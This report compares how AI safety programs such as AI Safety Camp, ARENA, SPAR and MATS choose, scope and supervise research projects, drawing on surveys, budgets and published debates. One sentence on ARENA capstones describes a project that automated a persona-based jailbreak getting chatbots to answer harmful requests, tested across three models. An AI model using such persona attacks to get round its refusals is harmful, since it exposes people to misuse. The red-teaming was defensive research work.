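AI Safety Camp can't rely on reputation in the same way, because many of its leads don't have one yet. The camp considers applicants qualified to lead a research project if they are at least a year into a PhD, have completed an AI safety research program, or have done a research internship at an AI safety organization. Other research experience can count too, so a former team member can return as a lead. For projects to stop harmful AI development, leads must have overseen similar work before or have a solid plan to recruit people who have. For example, someone who wants to organize tech workers needs organizing experience.

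Leads can build on someone else's idea as long as they cite it, understand it and can explain why they want to pursue it. They can submit two proposals but lead only one project.

The first draft of a proposal can be rough. Everyone who applies on time gets at least one call with an organizer, usually followed by comments on the proposal. The organizer whose views are closest to the proposal helps the applicant develop the best version of it. Organizers then judge the revised version by its theory of change, its plan and fit with the camp, its possible harms, and the lead's skills and commitment. They may advise a very ambitious applicant to take on a smaller part of the original goal for the camp project.

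When a proposal is paired with an organizer who shares the lead's assumptions, the organizer can give more useful advice on the details but is less likely to notice if those assumptions are wrong. Comments from former leads and other trusted people may correct for this if those people have different views.

AI Safety Camp described individual feedback on project proposals as the biggest bottleneck in its system and asked for volunteers to help. Its ninth edition, in early 2024, had 159 participants and two staff, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors.

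In later budgets for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp planned 25 projects with two organizers and 35 with three. It took somewhat more than 25 without a third organizer. In an undated appeal, apparently for that edition, AI Safety Camp reported that Robert Kralisch, who handles research projects, "just managed" to evaluate 31 proposals and give thoughtful feedback on them. He accepted 19.

Kralisch's acceptance rate was 61%, while MATS accepted about 44% of its would-be mentors for Winter 2024-25. The comparison is a little unfair to the camp because its applicants could revise their plans before the decision, and some of the 19 accepted might have been rejected on their first drafts.

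Ellen reviews the projects on stopping or pausing AI. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, he limits these to projects that are "well-scoped around an aim to robustly help pause/stop AI" and that take account of other communities' concerns about the technology. They made up four of the 29 projects listed for the ninth edition and ten of Kralisch's 31 later proposals, so Ellen's judgment now affects much more of the program.

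Donors can also affect the mix of projects. The organizers used to resist letting funders support a particular kind of project because they feared it would cause internal conflict. They now accept earmarked gifts of $5,000 or more, and two donors have given a total of $15,000 for the stop and pause projects.

Once the project list is public, the project leads handle recruitment. In the ninth edition, AI Safety Camp told applicants to write for the lead of their favorite project, because leads would read the applications themselves. The organizers helped only when a project received an overwhelming number of applications. Leads interviewed candidates during December and made the final choice.

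### The proposal template

AI Safety Camp gives project leads a template with six headings for their plans and asks them to write for potential applicants, because the final version goes on the website. Each plan therefore also has to work as a job advertisement. This encourages leads to explain the project clearly, but it may also tempt them to oversell it.

The organizers give four accepted projects from the ninth edition as examples. In one, *AISC project TinyEvals*, the lead proposed to study TinyStories, a set of small language models trained only on children's stories written by ChatGPT. These models write simple, coherent English far better than earlier models of about the same size.

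Under the first heading, "Summary", the lead has to give readers enough information in 50 to 200 words to decide whether to read on. The TinyEvals summary introduces the models and states the hope that existing interpretability techniques can thoroughly explain most of what the models do. Its goal for the camp is a paper that systematically identifies and characterizes the models' capabilities.

Most of the document comes under the second heading, "The non-summary". The organizers offer questions for leads who don't know what to write, beginning with the theory of change, which is how the project would reduce the risk from very advanced AI if it succeeded. The TinyEvals lead argued that thoroughly understanding these models would be a major milestone for interpretability. A reviewer could accept that and still want to know how the milestone would make a dangerous system safer.

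A separate question covers assumptions about how AI or society would work. Each step in a theory of change can look reasonable even if the theory depends on an unlikely future. For TinyEvals, one such assumption is that lessons from a tiny model trained on children's stories would apply to models large enough to be dangerous. If they don't, the team could do everything right and still have little effect on risk.

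Leads then list the steps of the project and say which one comes first. This is a good test of whether a plan is ready. A team of strangers working a few hours a week can easily spend its first two weeks deciding where to begin. In a project like TinyEvals, the team would probably start by finding out what the models can do, because it has to identify a capability before it can explain it.

The organizers also ask what could go wrong and what the lead would do about it. The obvious risk for TinyEvals was that existing techniques would fail to explain the models. The lead's goal allowed for this, since a careful catalogue of capabilities would still help the next researchers who tried to explain them.

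The scope questions deal most directly with projects that are too big. Leads state what the project includes and excludes, then describe its most and least ambitious versions. For TinyEvals, thoroughly explaining most capabilities would be near the ambitious end, and the catalogue would be more modest. The lead also limited the project to one set of small models and to existing techniques, so the team wouldn't have to invent new ones.

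Asking the lead to describe the smallest version of the project in October also lets an organizer check that that version is still worth doing, long before the team runs short of time and has to make cuts.

Under "Output", the lead decides what the project will produce, such as a blog post, paper, code or web tool, and how to share it. The TinyEvals team aimed for a paper, so they had to leave time for writing as well as experiments.

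"Risks and downsides" covers ways the project could make the world worse, not ways it could fail. The usual worry is that safety research will help people build more capable AI, and the camp rejects projects the organizers think would advance capabilities more than safety. With TinyEvals, somebody might use an explanation of how small models learn English to train better models. That risk seems low for models this limited. The organizers accept that some projects have no notable risks.

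Under "Acknowledgements," leads credit the people and writing behind the proposal. Credit matters more here than in most applications because leads are free to borrow ideas.

The last heading, "Team", covers the number of people, the lead's background and weekly hours, any defined roles, and the skills needed. A team normally has three to five people, including the lead. Leads distinguish the minimum skills every member needs from those they would ideally like. They also say which necessary skills they lack themselves. For example, if a project needs a lawyer and the lead isn't one, the plan depends on a lawyer applying.

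None of the template's headings covers previous research, so a lead could complete it without checking whether somebody had already answered the question, although an organizer or commenter might catch this. Leads also aren't asked for a budget or for the hours each step will take. Adding up the hours would be a simple way to check whether a plan fits into three months.

Project plans can still change after acceptance. While recruiting a team for TinyEvals, the lead described the project as "not set in stone" and asked for feedback. The lead had already chosen the models, the general approach and the kind of result, but people who joined could presumably influence the details.

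### Why a camp lead is also a participant

SPAR mentors mainly supervise, while AI Safety Camp leads do research alongside their teams. In the camp's ninth edition, other team members had to commit at least five hours a week. Leads must now commit at least ten, so a lead could easily do more of the research than anyone else on the team.

In the outputs from its tenth edition, AI Safety Camp lists leads among the team members, generally naming the lead first.

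Linsefors has argued that leading a project is much easier than mentoring someone. A mentor is supposed to help people develop as researchers, whereas a lead has to produce a plan and carry it out with others. Leads can also mentor their team, but that isn't their main job. She also thought the leads' active involvement largely made up for their lack of experience, since they were there when problems came up.

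This is plausible for practical problems, since a lead who writes code with the team will quickly notice if the data is unusable. Working alongside the team helps less when the lead's own idea is the problem, because the other members may not know more than the lead does. An experienced SPAR mentor can tell a mentee that an approach has failed before, while a camp team may have to discover that for itself.

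Under this arrangement, the lead practices choosing a question, defending it to reviewers, recruiting and managing, while team members practice research on a question that the lead and organizers settled months earlier. Leading is clearly better training for choosing problems, but each project has only one or two leads.

A coordinator can take over some administration, such as scheduling meetings and checking on progress. The lead remains responsible if the coordinator fails, and decides how to change direction when the research doesn't go as planned.

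### The dispute over project quality

Because the camp has so few requirements for leads, it depends on its organizers to keep weak projects out. A public argument over whether they do this well enough began in January 2024, when Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors published *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), an appeal for money to keep the program running.

One commenter, Thomas Kwa, suspected that funders had good reasons for turning down AI Safety Camp. He argued that the camp could no longer expect the best applicants because MATS had become more prestigious. In a list of papers from camp projects, he found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. He considered this a poor rate, given that the most recent camp had 52 participants by his count.

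Oliver Habryka's criticism was more directly about the projects. He had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, by looking at the leads and teams for what he recalled as the 2023 edition. Almost none of the research directions or leads excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. He had a good opinion of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he didn't think their track record was very informative, because the leads now seemed markedly worse to him and the camp relied on them more.

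Linsefors replied to Kwa that the camp wasn't trying to be MATS. She agreed that its participants were less talented on average, but said that MATS can't take everyone worth training and sometimes misses good people, some of whom go to the camp first and MATS later. She added that the camp doesn't compete for well-known mentors, because it finds leads whom programs like MATS have never heard of. She thought most of the camp's value came from what people learned, so the direct output of projects, such as papers, was a poor measure of it.

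She said she filtered little and accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a theory of change that worked under reasonable and consistent assumptions, and no large downside. Her only strict requirement was that leads had actually thought about AI risk and why their plan could help, which she discussed with every lead in her half of the program. She believed the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet, and that people would find it only if they could follow their own ideas.

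She answered the worry that this wastes participants' time by saying that participants are adults. The camp requires each plan to contain enough information for people to decide whether to join. She said that one person from the previous edition had regretted taking part, but that she regularly met alumni who had found it useful. She conceded that the organizers could help leads produce better projects if they had more staff.

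Her answer about adults is only partly convincing, because many of the camp's recruits are new to AI safety, and a detailed plan helps them much less than it helps an experienced reader. Still, a team member who gives five hours a week to a weak project loses far less time than a MATS fellow, who would lose a full-time summer.

Kwa also questioned whether Ellen could recognize good research, because Ellen had promoted technical writing on AI risk that Kwa thought was almost certainly unsound. Linsefors replied that she and Ellen disagreed about whether alignment was possible, that each accepted projects independently, and that most projects were in her half. This answer was stronger in 2024 than it would be today, because Linsefors has since moved back to research and Ellen's share of the projects has grown. But Ellen's area also includes campaigns, which depend more on the lead's organizing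 experience than on a technical argument about AI.

A former participant who had given the camp €5,000 looked very briefly at the newer projects, and they seemed to him no worse on average than those in his own 2022 edition. This surprised him because established mentors had proposed the earlier projects. His view conflicts with Habryka's impression of a decline. Habryka's opinion probably deserves more weight because he had evaluated the leads and teams for a funding decision, but the two may have looked at different editions, and neither published ratings of individual projects.

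*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation that the organizers didn't commission, says stricter selection would probably improve topics but leaves open whether this would outweigh the effects on mentors' and groups' engagement. People may work harder on a mediocre idea of their own than on a better one from somebody else.

Habryka and Linsefors could both be right about the projects. If organizers accept almost anything with a reasonable plan, an experienced funder will find most of the list unexciting. They disagree about whether anyone can identify the valuable projects in advance. Kwa pointed out that a few successes account for most of the impact in research, and Linsefors agreed that this mattered. If those successes are unpredictable, this supports her approach, because the best strategy is then to start many projects with few resources for each. If a good evaluator can spot them,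 the camp would do better to run the few that Habryka liked and spend more time on each.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organizers commissioned, estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. That doesn't show whether the projects were good, because people can learn a lot from a project that was a bad idea. A better test would be to have several evaluators rate the proposals before the camp begins, then compare their ratings with what each team produces. This could start with Habryka's shortlist of teams.

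## How are ARENA capstones and longer projects fitted to the time available?

ARENA's capstone is the shortest project in any of the four programs. Participants have to choose a question and answer it within five working days, while some MATS fellows take two weeks to settle on one.

### A project in five days

After its fourth course, in autumn 2024, ARENA said the capstone lets participants consolidate what they have learned, study a part of technical safety that interests them in more depth, and "get a taste of what real AI safety research looks like". Participants choose their own projects. ARENA's main advice is to start from a published paper, and the course includes tutorials on reproducing one.

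In its call for applicants to the fifth course, ARENA gave an example of how a capstone could build on a tutorial. The tutorial covers a paper on how a language model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The paper identified the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that together produce the answer "Mary". It did this partly through path patching, which replaces the signal passing between two parts of the network to see whether the answer changes. A capstone could use path patching to interpret another circuit, or try to improve the method. Interpreting another circuit is safer, because the group starts with working code and only has to find out whether the method works there too. To improve path patching, the group would first have to find where it falls short.

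Participants usually know each other's working habits by the last week, since they have spent the course programming in pairs. They fill in a short form every day, and ARENA uses the answers to pair people who work well together. Teaching assistants are available throughout, and in 2023 outside researchers also mentored some capstones.

*ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, describes four capstones from the 2023 course as especially impressive. One group tried to find what made a maze-solving network tend to pursue the wrong goal. Another traced how a language model stores and moves information across a long prompt. A third automated an attack that persuades chatbots to play a character who will answer harmful requests, and tested it on three models in 43 categories of misuse. The last looked for signs of truthfulness inside GPT2-XL, an older language model. The maze and truthfulness projects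 both built on recent research, the first by studying the same network and the second by borrowing a method.

These four capstones give an inflated idea of what fits into a week. Several participants kept working on their capstones long after the course ended, and nearly half were still working on some form of theirs when O'Rourke and McDougall published their report. The test across three models and 43 categories was almost certainly not finished by the end of the week.

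### From ARENA 2.0 to ARENA 8.0

The capstone was fairly informal in 2023. ARENA (2023) told applicants that they might arrange to miss the week if they had another commitment. Participants didn't strictly have to choose an alignment topic, although all of them did. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted more standardized project reporting requirements, so that ARENA could judge each project on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clear and replicable results, and code quality. They also planned to use capstones and paper replications to cover subjects with no taught chapter, such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check).

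The course grew from 11 participants to 33 the next year. ARENA thought many of the 2024 capstones could be published if somebody helped the participants continue. It planned to offer feedback, encourage participants to write up their results, and introduce them to collaborators.

Participants in that course had also found its ending abrupt, so for the fifth course, in spring 2025, ARENA made the capstone week a career week as well, with three talks on finding work in AI safety and individual conversations with former participants. It has kept this arrangement since. The talks leave less time for what is already the shortest project in the field, but they may be worth it for participants who will be looking for a job as soon as the course ends.

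ARENA's end-of-course surveys give some idea of how participants value the capstone.

| Course | Capstone was their favorite part | Found the program too short |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0, spring 2025 | 8 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | 5 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| 7.0, early 2026 | 4 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 3 of 26 | 6 of 26 |

The capstone's share of the votes fell from 29% to 12%, even though the summer 2026 survey counted capstones and careers together. The career talks can't easily explain the fall, because the fifth course already had them. Each person could name only one favorite, so better teaching elsewhere in the course would also reduce the capstone's share. Each course had fewer than 30 people, so a few votes make a large difference.

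A minority of participants want a longer capstone. ARENA reported after the sixth course that participants who found the course too short mainly wanted more time for interpretability and for their capstones. After the seventh, some participants suggested turning the capstone into a longer research sprint, and ARENA heard similar suggestions after the eighth. ARENA has kept the course at five weeks, but the eighth course included a hackathon, and participants liked having a second chance to run a small project of their own.

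Other organizers have kept roughly the same balance between teaching and research. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a Finnish course for 12 people that used ARENA's curriculum, with five weeks of remote teaching followed by one week of research in person. This makes sense if money for travel and housing is short, since people can work through exercises at home more easily than they can start a research project with strangers online.

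### Should research sprints replace the teaching?

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* recommended spending most of the program on projects instead of coursework. Participants would learn ARENA's material beforehand, so the program would need less help from teaching assistants. It would start with a week of training in research tools, workflows and non-technical skills, followed by four one-week projects. The first would be on interpretability and the second on evaluations. In the third, participants would use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. In the fourth, they would pursue a topic of their choice or contribute to open-source software.

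According to the proposal, most people admitted to ARENA could already do solid research sprints, and four sprints would be worth much more than the taught course. It bases this central claim on a post by Neel Nanda. It also suggests that ARENA's alumni may do well largely because ARENA selects people who would have done well anyway. Four people from ARBOx, a two-week version of the course in Oxford, had gone on to elite fellowships, and the proposal's guess is that they'd had a very good chance of getting in without ARBOx.

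James, one of ARENA's organizers, liked the idea of week-long sprints but not as a replacement for the course. He said that teaching assistants weren't ARENA's main obstacle to growth, and that inexperienced people doing open-ended research would probably need more of their help. He instead took the ARBOx cases as a sign that a structured course makes people better applicants. In an unpublished analysis of people near its admission threshold, ARENA found that attending affected what they did next. James conceded that the effect could come from having ARENA on a CV.

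James also conceded that four weeks of sprints would probably be more effective than the course for people who already knew the material. But he doubted that enough of them would apply, because people generally struggle to get through ARENA's material alone. The summer 2026 survey supports him. Participants estimated that learning the material by themselves would have taken nearly ten weeks, and one said that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all. But these participants chose a taught course, so they may find self-study harder than the people the proposal is meant for.

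The case for teaching is also much stronger for some weeks than others. Participants estimated that learning the reinforcement learning week's material on their own would have taken 3.3 weeks, compared with 1.3 for the evaluations week. If ARENA wanted to try one more sprint, replacing the evaluations week would therefore lose the least benefit from teaching, although several people who criticized that week still wanted ARENA to keep it.

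James also argued that plenty of programs already offer research projects, while few teach the skills for them. In his view, ARENA graduates who want to do more research can apply to SPAR or MATS, but people who leave a research program with poor engineering skills have fewer places to improve them. The president of the student group that runs ARBOx took a middle position. He agreed that a minority of ARENA's exercises provide most of its value, which favors a shorter course for people with little time. But he thought most people with more time would learn faster by taking all of ARENA and adding a few sprints afterward.

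The proposal wouldn't satisfy the participants who asked for a longer capstone. Four separate one-week sprints would give them more practice at choosing a question and finishing on time, but no chance to attempt a bigger project.

### Counting the hours

The simplest estimate of a project's size is the number of weeks multiplied by the hours per week and the number of people.

| | Weeks | Hours a week | Hours per person | Hours per project |
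|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA capstone | 1 | 40 at most | 40 at most | 120 at most for a group of three |
| SPAR | 13 | 5–20 | 65–260 | 260–1,040 for four mentees |
| AI Safety Camp | 14 | 10 | 140 | 560 for a team of four |
| MATS | 10–12 | 40 | 400–480 | 400–480 for one fellow |

The figure for AI Safety Camp is the least certain. A team member working the ninth edition's minimum of five hours a week would have only 70 hours over the same period. MATS says exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities can ask to work 20 hours a week, which would give them 200 to 240 hours.

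A SPAR team of four, each working ten hours a week, has 520 hours in total, more than a full-time MATS fellow. But four people rarely get four times as much done. If four mentees each work five hours a week, a one-hour weekly meeting uses a fifth of the project's total time, compared with a twentieth if they each work 20 hours. Teams gain most when the work divides easily, for example when each person can test a different model, and least when everybody has to wait for one person to fix the code.

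MATS fellows also lose more research time than the table suggests. Suppose a fellow on the ten-week program settles on a question at the end of the second week and keeps the last week for writing up and presenting her results. She has seven weeks left for research, or 280 hours. A SPAR mentee who works 20 hours a week has 260 hours, and her mentor chose the question before she applied. She still has to spend some of those hours writing reports, but the difference in research time between the two programs is much smaller than it first appears.

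Another advantage of part-time projects is that delays disrupt them less. A SPAR mentee who has to wait three days for access to a model may lose no working time, because she wasn't going to work on those days, while an ARENA group would lose more than half of its project time.

### An illustration: one question, four budgets

The projects below illustrate what could fit into these amounts of time, using the earlier invented question of whether a lie detector built on English text still works when a model lies in French. Their numbers are guesses.

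Suppose the detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that labels a model's internal activity as honest or dishonest. ARENA now teaches linear probes, so its participants would know how to build one. The hypothesis is that the probe becomes less accurate in languages other than English.

| Budget | What the project tests | What to cut first | What remains if the hypothesis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
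| ARENA: three people, under 120 hours | One published probe on one small model, with 200 true and false statements in each language | A second model | Evidence that this probe works about as well in French |
| SPAR: four mentees, 520 hours | Lies that two models tell when instructed to, in English, French and three other languages | Languages nobody on the team reads | A careful English–French comparison and a set of checked examples |
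| AI Safety Camp: team of four, 560 hours | Three published detectors, in languages the team members speak | The third detector | A multilingual test set that other researchers can reuse |
| MATS: one fellow, 280 hours | Why the probe fails, and whether training it on several languages helps | The attempt to fix it | Evidence from several models on how widely the probe works |

The ARENA group gives up the most. A model that reads a false statement isn't lying, so the group is no longer really testing a lie detector. That is acceptable in a course meant to teach research skills, but a SPAR mentor would have more trouble reconciling it with SPAR's theory-of-change requirement.

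The group should run the English test even though the result is already published. Without it, a bad score in French could be due to the language or to a bug in the group's code. This suits ARENA's preference for replications, since reproducing the English result is both a capstone in itself and the first step of a more ambitious one. The group also needs to check the translations, for example by translating some French statements back into English and running the probe on those. If its accuracy drops there too, the translation is probably at fault.

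Nor should they cut the number of statements very far. If the probe is right 90% of the time in both languages, the margin of error on the difference between them, with 200 separate statements in each, is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.06,$$

or six percentage points. With ten statements in each language, the margin is roughly 26 points. A group that found no difference with ten statements would have learned almost nothing, because the probe could be much worse in French without the test showing it. With 200, finding no difference is a modest but real result. (Using translations of the same statements would usually make the comparison somewhat more precise.)

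So the group should cut breadth before it cuts the checks that make a result believable. It can drop a model or a language and still have good support for a smaller claim, but without the English test or most of the statements, it would have little evidence for the original claim. ARENA's planned capstone criteria support this choice, since they include clear, replicable results but not breadth.

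Longer projects leave time to check early whether the hypothesis is wrong. The MATS fellow in the illustration could run the ARENA version during a trial week like the one in the Anthropic stream. If the probe works well in French, she has no failure to explain, and it is much better to learn that in week 1 than in week 6. AI Safety Camp addresses the same problem in writing by asking leads to describe the least ambitious version of their projects.

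A SPAR team could aim to finish the English–French comparison on one model by its midterm report, so that later work adds to a result it already has. A team that spends the first half collecting examples in five languages may reach the midterm without having tested anything. Similarly, MATS concluded from its 2024 extension phase that fellows tend to concentrate on hands-on tasks, and that many would benefit from setting milestones and planning around conference deadlines.

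It also helps to find out who has worked on the question before. MATS described new fellows who were extending a former fellow's research, at first without knowing it, and nobody had introduced them to that fellow. In a ten-week project, one conversation with the earlier researcher could save days of repeating old mistakes.

### When ten weeks aren't enough

Many MATS projects need more time than the main phase allows, however well the fellow plans. Almost all fellows in the 2024 extension applied because they wanted to continue their research. They generally felt that in ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. The extension is meant to give them time to finish experiments, write papers and plan their next career steps. Sara Price, a fellow, called it "the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more time to explore independently and to work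 with people from other streams.

In 2024, the MATS extension lasted four months, from April 1 to July 25, or about 660 hours of full-time work. It now lasts 6 to 12 months, or roughly 1,040 to 2,080 hours, and usually begins about two weeks after the main phase. A fellow who stays for the full year therefore does most of her research in the program during the extension.

Most applicants get in.

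| Extension | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| 2024 | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| Recent cohorts | Not given | Not given | Roughly 80% |

These rates overstate the chance that a project will get more time, because some fellows don't apply. The winter cohort before the 2024 extension had 63 fellows, so if all 50 applicants came from it, 57% of the cohort continued. Some of the others may have had jobs or degrees to return to, but a new fellow can't count on an extension when choosing a project.

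In 2024, MATS decided whether to grant extensions based on the mentor's endorsement, the quality of the research plan, and whether the fellow had secured outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS now describes the extension as funded and offers it to fellows who showed strong research potential in the main phase. Under either set of criteria, a fellow who spends ten weeks on the groundwork for a large project has less to show when she applies than one who has answered a small part of the question. The French test would make a good first part, and the fellow could look for the reason for the failure and try to fix it during the extension.

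Fellows get less supervision during the extra months. In the 2024 extension, mentors usually met fellows less often than in the main phase, which was partly why fellows found research managers more helpful. There were also fewer events to take up fellows' time.

Fellows also did not always have the full four months to get a paper ready. Those who wanted to submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had a deadline of May 22. This gave them about seven weeks from the start of the extension, less time than the main phase. When MATS asked fellows how their output compared with their original goals, they split evenly between falling short, meeting them and exceeding them.

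## Should the mentor or the participant propose the project?

At MATS and SPAR, the mentor usually writes the research question or has a large part in shaping it. The main argument for this is that it leads to better research. The main argument for letting participants propose projects is that it trains them, since finding one good question should make them better at finding the next. Both arguments depend on how mentors and newcomers behave, and MATS's surveys and researchers' published advice give some evidence about that.

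### What mentors know

One fellow in MATS's Winter 2023-24 cohort found the mentor's advice on research directions consistently good and added, "I would have done waaaaay less valuable research on my own." There is a good reason to think the fellow was right, although nobody can check what the fellow would have done alone, and a newcomer will probably judge value by the mentor's standards.

In *My research process*, Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out poor and improves with training data. Researchers may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but they may wait months or even years to learn whether they chose a good research problem. An experienced mentor has seen many such choices play out, while a newcomer may have seen none. Nanda therefore considers it normal to rely heavily on mentors or established research directions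 early in a career.

MATS fellows may be less dependent than this suggests, judging by their mentors' ratings. Halfway through the winter program, mentors gave fellows an average of 7.2 out of 10 for research taste. When fellows rated themselves, an 8 meant they could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and a 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily what to try next. If the mentors used the scale the same way, they thought the average fellow could nearly manage alone. The mentors may have been generous, since they had chosen these fellows themselves. MATS had accepted only 15% of its 429 applicants, so a SPAR mentee who is still an undergraduate may need far more help.

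Mentors can also be wrong about which questions matter. In one online discussion, a researcher advised readers not to copy the way a prominent alignment researcher chose projects. Seniority can't settle a dispute like that, but it is more useful for judging feasibility, because either researcher would probably notice if an experiment needed data that nobody had.

Besides judgment, mentors can supply code, data and colleagues. The fellow who praised the mentor's advice also quickly learned a lot of engineering from one of the mentor's collaborators. Suppose the fellow with the French lie-detector test had a mentor who built the original English probe. The mentor could give her the trained probe, the test statements and a warning about a known bug, which might save her a week. She would get the same help if the French test had been her own idea, because this advantage depends on how close the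 project is to the mentor's research.

### Do mentors give more attention to their own ideas?

Mentors have a reason to propose projects from their own research. In the winter survey, 74% of mentors said that mentoring took time away from projects they were pursuing outside MATS. If a fellow works on one of those projects, the mentor gets some of that time back. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a mentor in that cohort, was glad to make progress on ideas he thought were important but hadn't had time for. Another mentor said that a project on benchmarking interpretability was getting done only because of the program.

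But many mentors had other reasons to take part. The benefits they mentioned most often included helping new researchers and gaining experience as a mentor, as well as advancing their own projects. One mentor thought the research output mattered less than the mentoring experience, which meant they could supervise more people three to six months sooner. Such mentors may give a fellow's idea as much attention as their own.

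Mentors also got less help with their own agendas than they had expected. MATS attributes this to first-time mentors hoping for too much, which is plausible because 16 of the 23 mentors were new. But mentors would be just as disappointed if their fellows had drifted toward their own questions. Mentors should plan smaller projects if their expectations were too high, but if fellows drifted, mentors who want help with their agendas should define the assigned projects more tightly. Comparing new mentors with returning ones would help distinguish these explanations, because returning mentors already know what fits into ten weeks.

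Fellows' comments show that it can be hard to tell freedom from neglect. The fellow who valued the intellectual freedom of having a mentor who knew the project only in outline also gave that mentorship the lowest rating, "little or no value added." The fellow got enough research advice from another fellow, a research manager and conversations with others in the cohort. The mentor may have paid less attention because the project wasn't theirs, or may have been too busy to do more than approve whatever the fellow chose.

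Fellows can also be disappointed when a mentor directs their project closely. Another fellow realized too late that their mentor wanted them to code and not discuss the high-level questions.

A mentor's attention matters because it is scarce. The median fellow reported two hours of communication with a mentor each week, or 20 hours over the program. If the mentor needs three of those hours to learn the background to an unfamiliar question, 15% of the supervision is used up before the advice becomes useful. A participant who proposes a project outside her mentor's field will probably lose time this way even if her mentor is enthusiastic.

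### Learning to choose

Choosing questions is part of a researcher's job, so a program that never lets participants practice it leaves a gap in their training. Winter 2023-24 fellows rated themselves out of 10 before and after the program. Their scores rose by 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge and 1.53 for technical skill, but by only 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for building a theory of change. The last two may have improved less because mentors made many of the decisions, or because judgment is slow to learn no matter who chooses the project. The differences are small, and fellows who discover how hard it is to choose a problem may rate themselves lower.

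Letting participants choose their own projects doesn't necessarily teach them much about choosing good ones. If it takes months to find out whether a question was good, a fellow who picks one question for a ten-week project may leave before she knows. Nanda advises beginners in interpretability to start with projects of one to five days, then move to sprints of one or two weeks with a review after each. Ten weeks is enough for five to ten of these sprints, which would give her much more practice at choosing, though only among questions small enough for a sprint.

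A participant can also practice judgment on a question someone else chose. Nanda recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it, investigating any surprise, and restating the mentor's reasoning until both agree that the participant understands it. This takes very little time, and a participant could do it every week. However, they would be learning one mentor's judgment, including that mentor's mistakes.

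Participants may learn some lessons only by pursuing their own ideas. Nanda often mentors people who start out far too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism, and he finds that it helps a lot when some of those ideas fail. An assigned project that fails probably doesn't teach the same lesson, because the participant can blame whoever assigned it. But a participant could learn most of it by trying her own idea for two weeks and seeing it fail, without spending a whole fellowship on it.

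### What researchers advise newcomers

Published advice mostly tells beginners to rely on someone else's judgment, and sometimes to work on someone else's question. *Research Taste Exercises*, on interpretability researcher Chris Olah's website, warns against trying to find the perfect problem before doing any hands-on research. It suggests helping with someone else's project, which lets a newcomer learn about an area without a long commitment and should be less stressful than leading a project.

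*How to succeed as an early stage researcher* compares a new researcher to an entrepreneur who makes products for the wider research community. It argues that beginners don't yet know what is impactful, so they should respond to feedback from people they respect. A participant can follow this advice and still propose her own project, provided she checks whether other researchers would find it useful before spending a long time on it.

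*Getting started independently in AI safety* gives the opposite advice, telling people who have only time and motivation to just do a project and stop worrying about whether it is interesting or useful to anyone else. That is sensible for someone working alone, who uses only her own time and learns even from a pointless project. A fellowship project also takes up a mentor's time and a place that another applicant wanted, so a program has more reason to care about the result.

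Other writers leave room for participants to choose their own projects but try to make the choice less risky. *How (not) to choose a research project* offers heuristics for beginners, who find it very hard to know what to do. It also recommends getting information about a problem early, so that beginners can learn from the work which project ideas are useful. *AGI safety career advice* accepts that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and suggests that anyone who tries should pick research with fast feedback.

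All of this advice comes from experience, and people who succeeded by following a mentor may underrate proposing one's own project. But even the writers who encourage independence favor projects that quickly show beginners whether they have chosen badly.

### Ownership and new ideas

Supporters of participant-proposed projects also expect people to work harder on their own ideas. Nanda agrees that conviction helps researchers get through setbacks, but warns that people usually become convinced of their ideas long before their intuitions are right. If so, having proposed a project will keep a participant going whether the project is good or bad.

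Participants can also feel ownership of a project they didn't propose. One winter fellow praised a mentor for setting an ambitious agenda while "constantly empowering the team to drive it forward." Many of ARENA's 2023 participants continued their self-chosen capstones after the course. This fits the idea that ownership sustains effort, but ARENA had no assigned capstones for comparison.

The last argument is that if every question comes from an established mentor, fellowships will mostly extend the field's existing research. Linsefors defended AI Safety Camp's openness partly on these grounds. Participants can still do original work with a mentor, however. In the first cohort of the Astra Fellowship, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, and a scenario they began writing there became *AI 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might develop. One MATS mentor credited an earlier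 cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors," which change a model's behavior by adding to its internal activity.

A newcomer's own question is probably more valuable when she knows things her mentor doesn't. A virologist or a lawyer may see a problem that no machine learning researcher would think of. A recent computer science graduate is less likely to, because her mentor has usually read what she has and more. Programs that want new ideas should therefore give the most freedom to propose projects to people with expertise from outside the field, even if they have never done AI safety research. They will also need the most help finding out what others have already tried.

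### Arrangements in between

Many mentors let participants choose from a list of projects. The mentor still judges what is feasible, and participants have some commitment to the project they pick. Participants get to compare questions but don't learn to develop one from a vague interest, and their ideas can't widen the range of research unless the mentor accepts additions to the list. The list works best when the mentor explains why each question is there and what might go wrong with it, so that participants don't have to guess from the titles.

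Another compromise is to let participants propose an idea within the mentor's agenda. A team of mentors from New York University offered this in MATS's Winter 2023-24 program, where fellows could choose one of the team's projects or propose their own if it matched the mentors' interests. A fellow who proposes her own project this way learns to develop a question and still gets a mentor who knows the literature. But she loses the chance to pursue ideas that her mentor thinks are misguided, some of which will be good.

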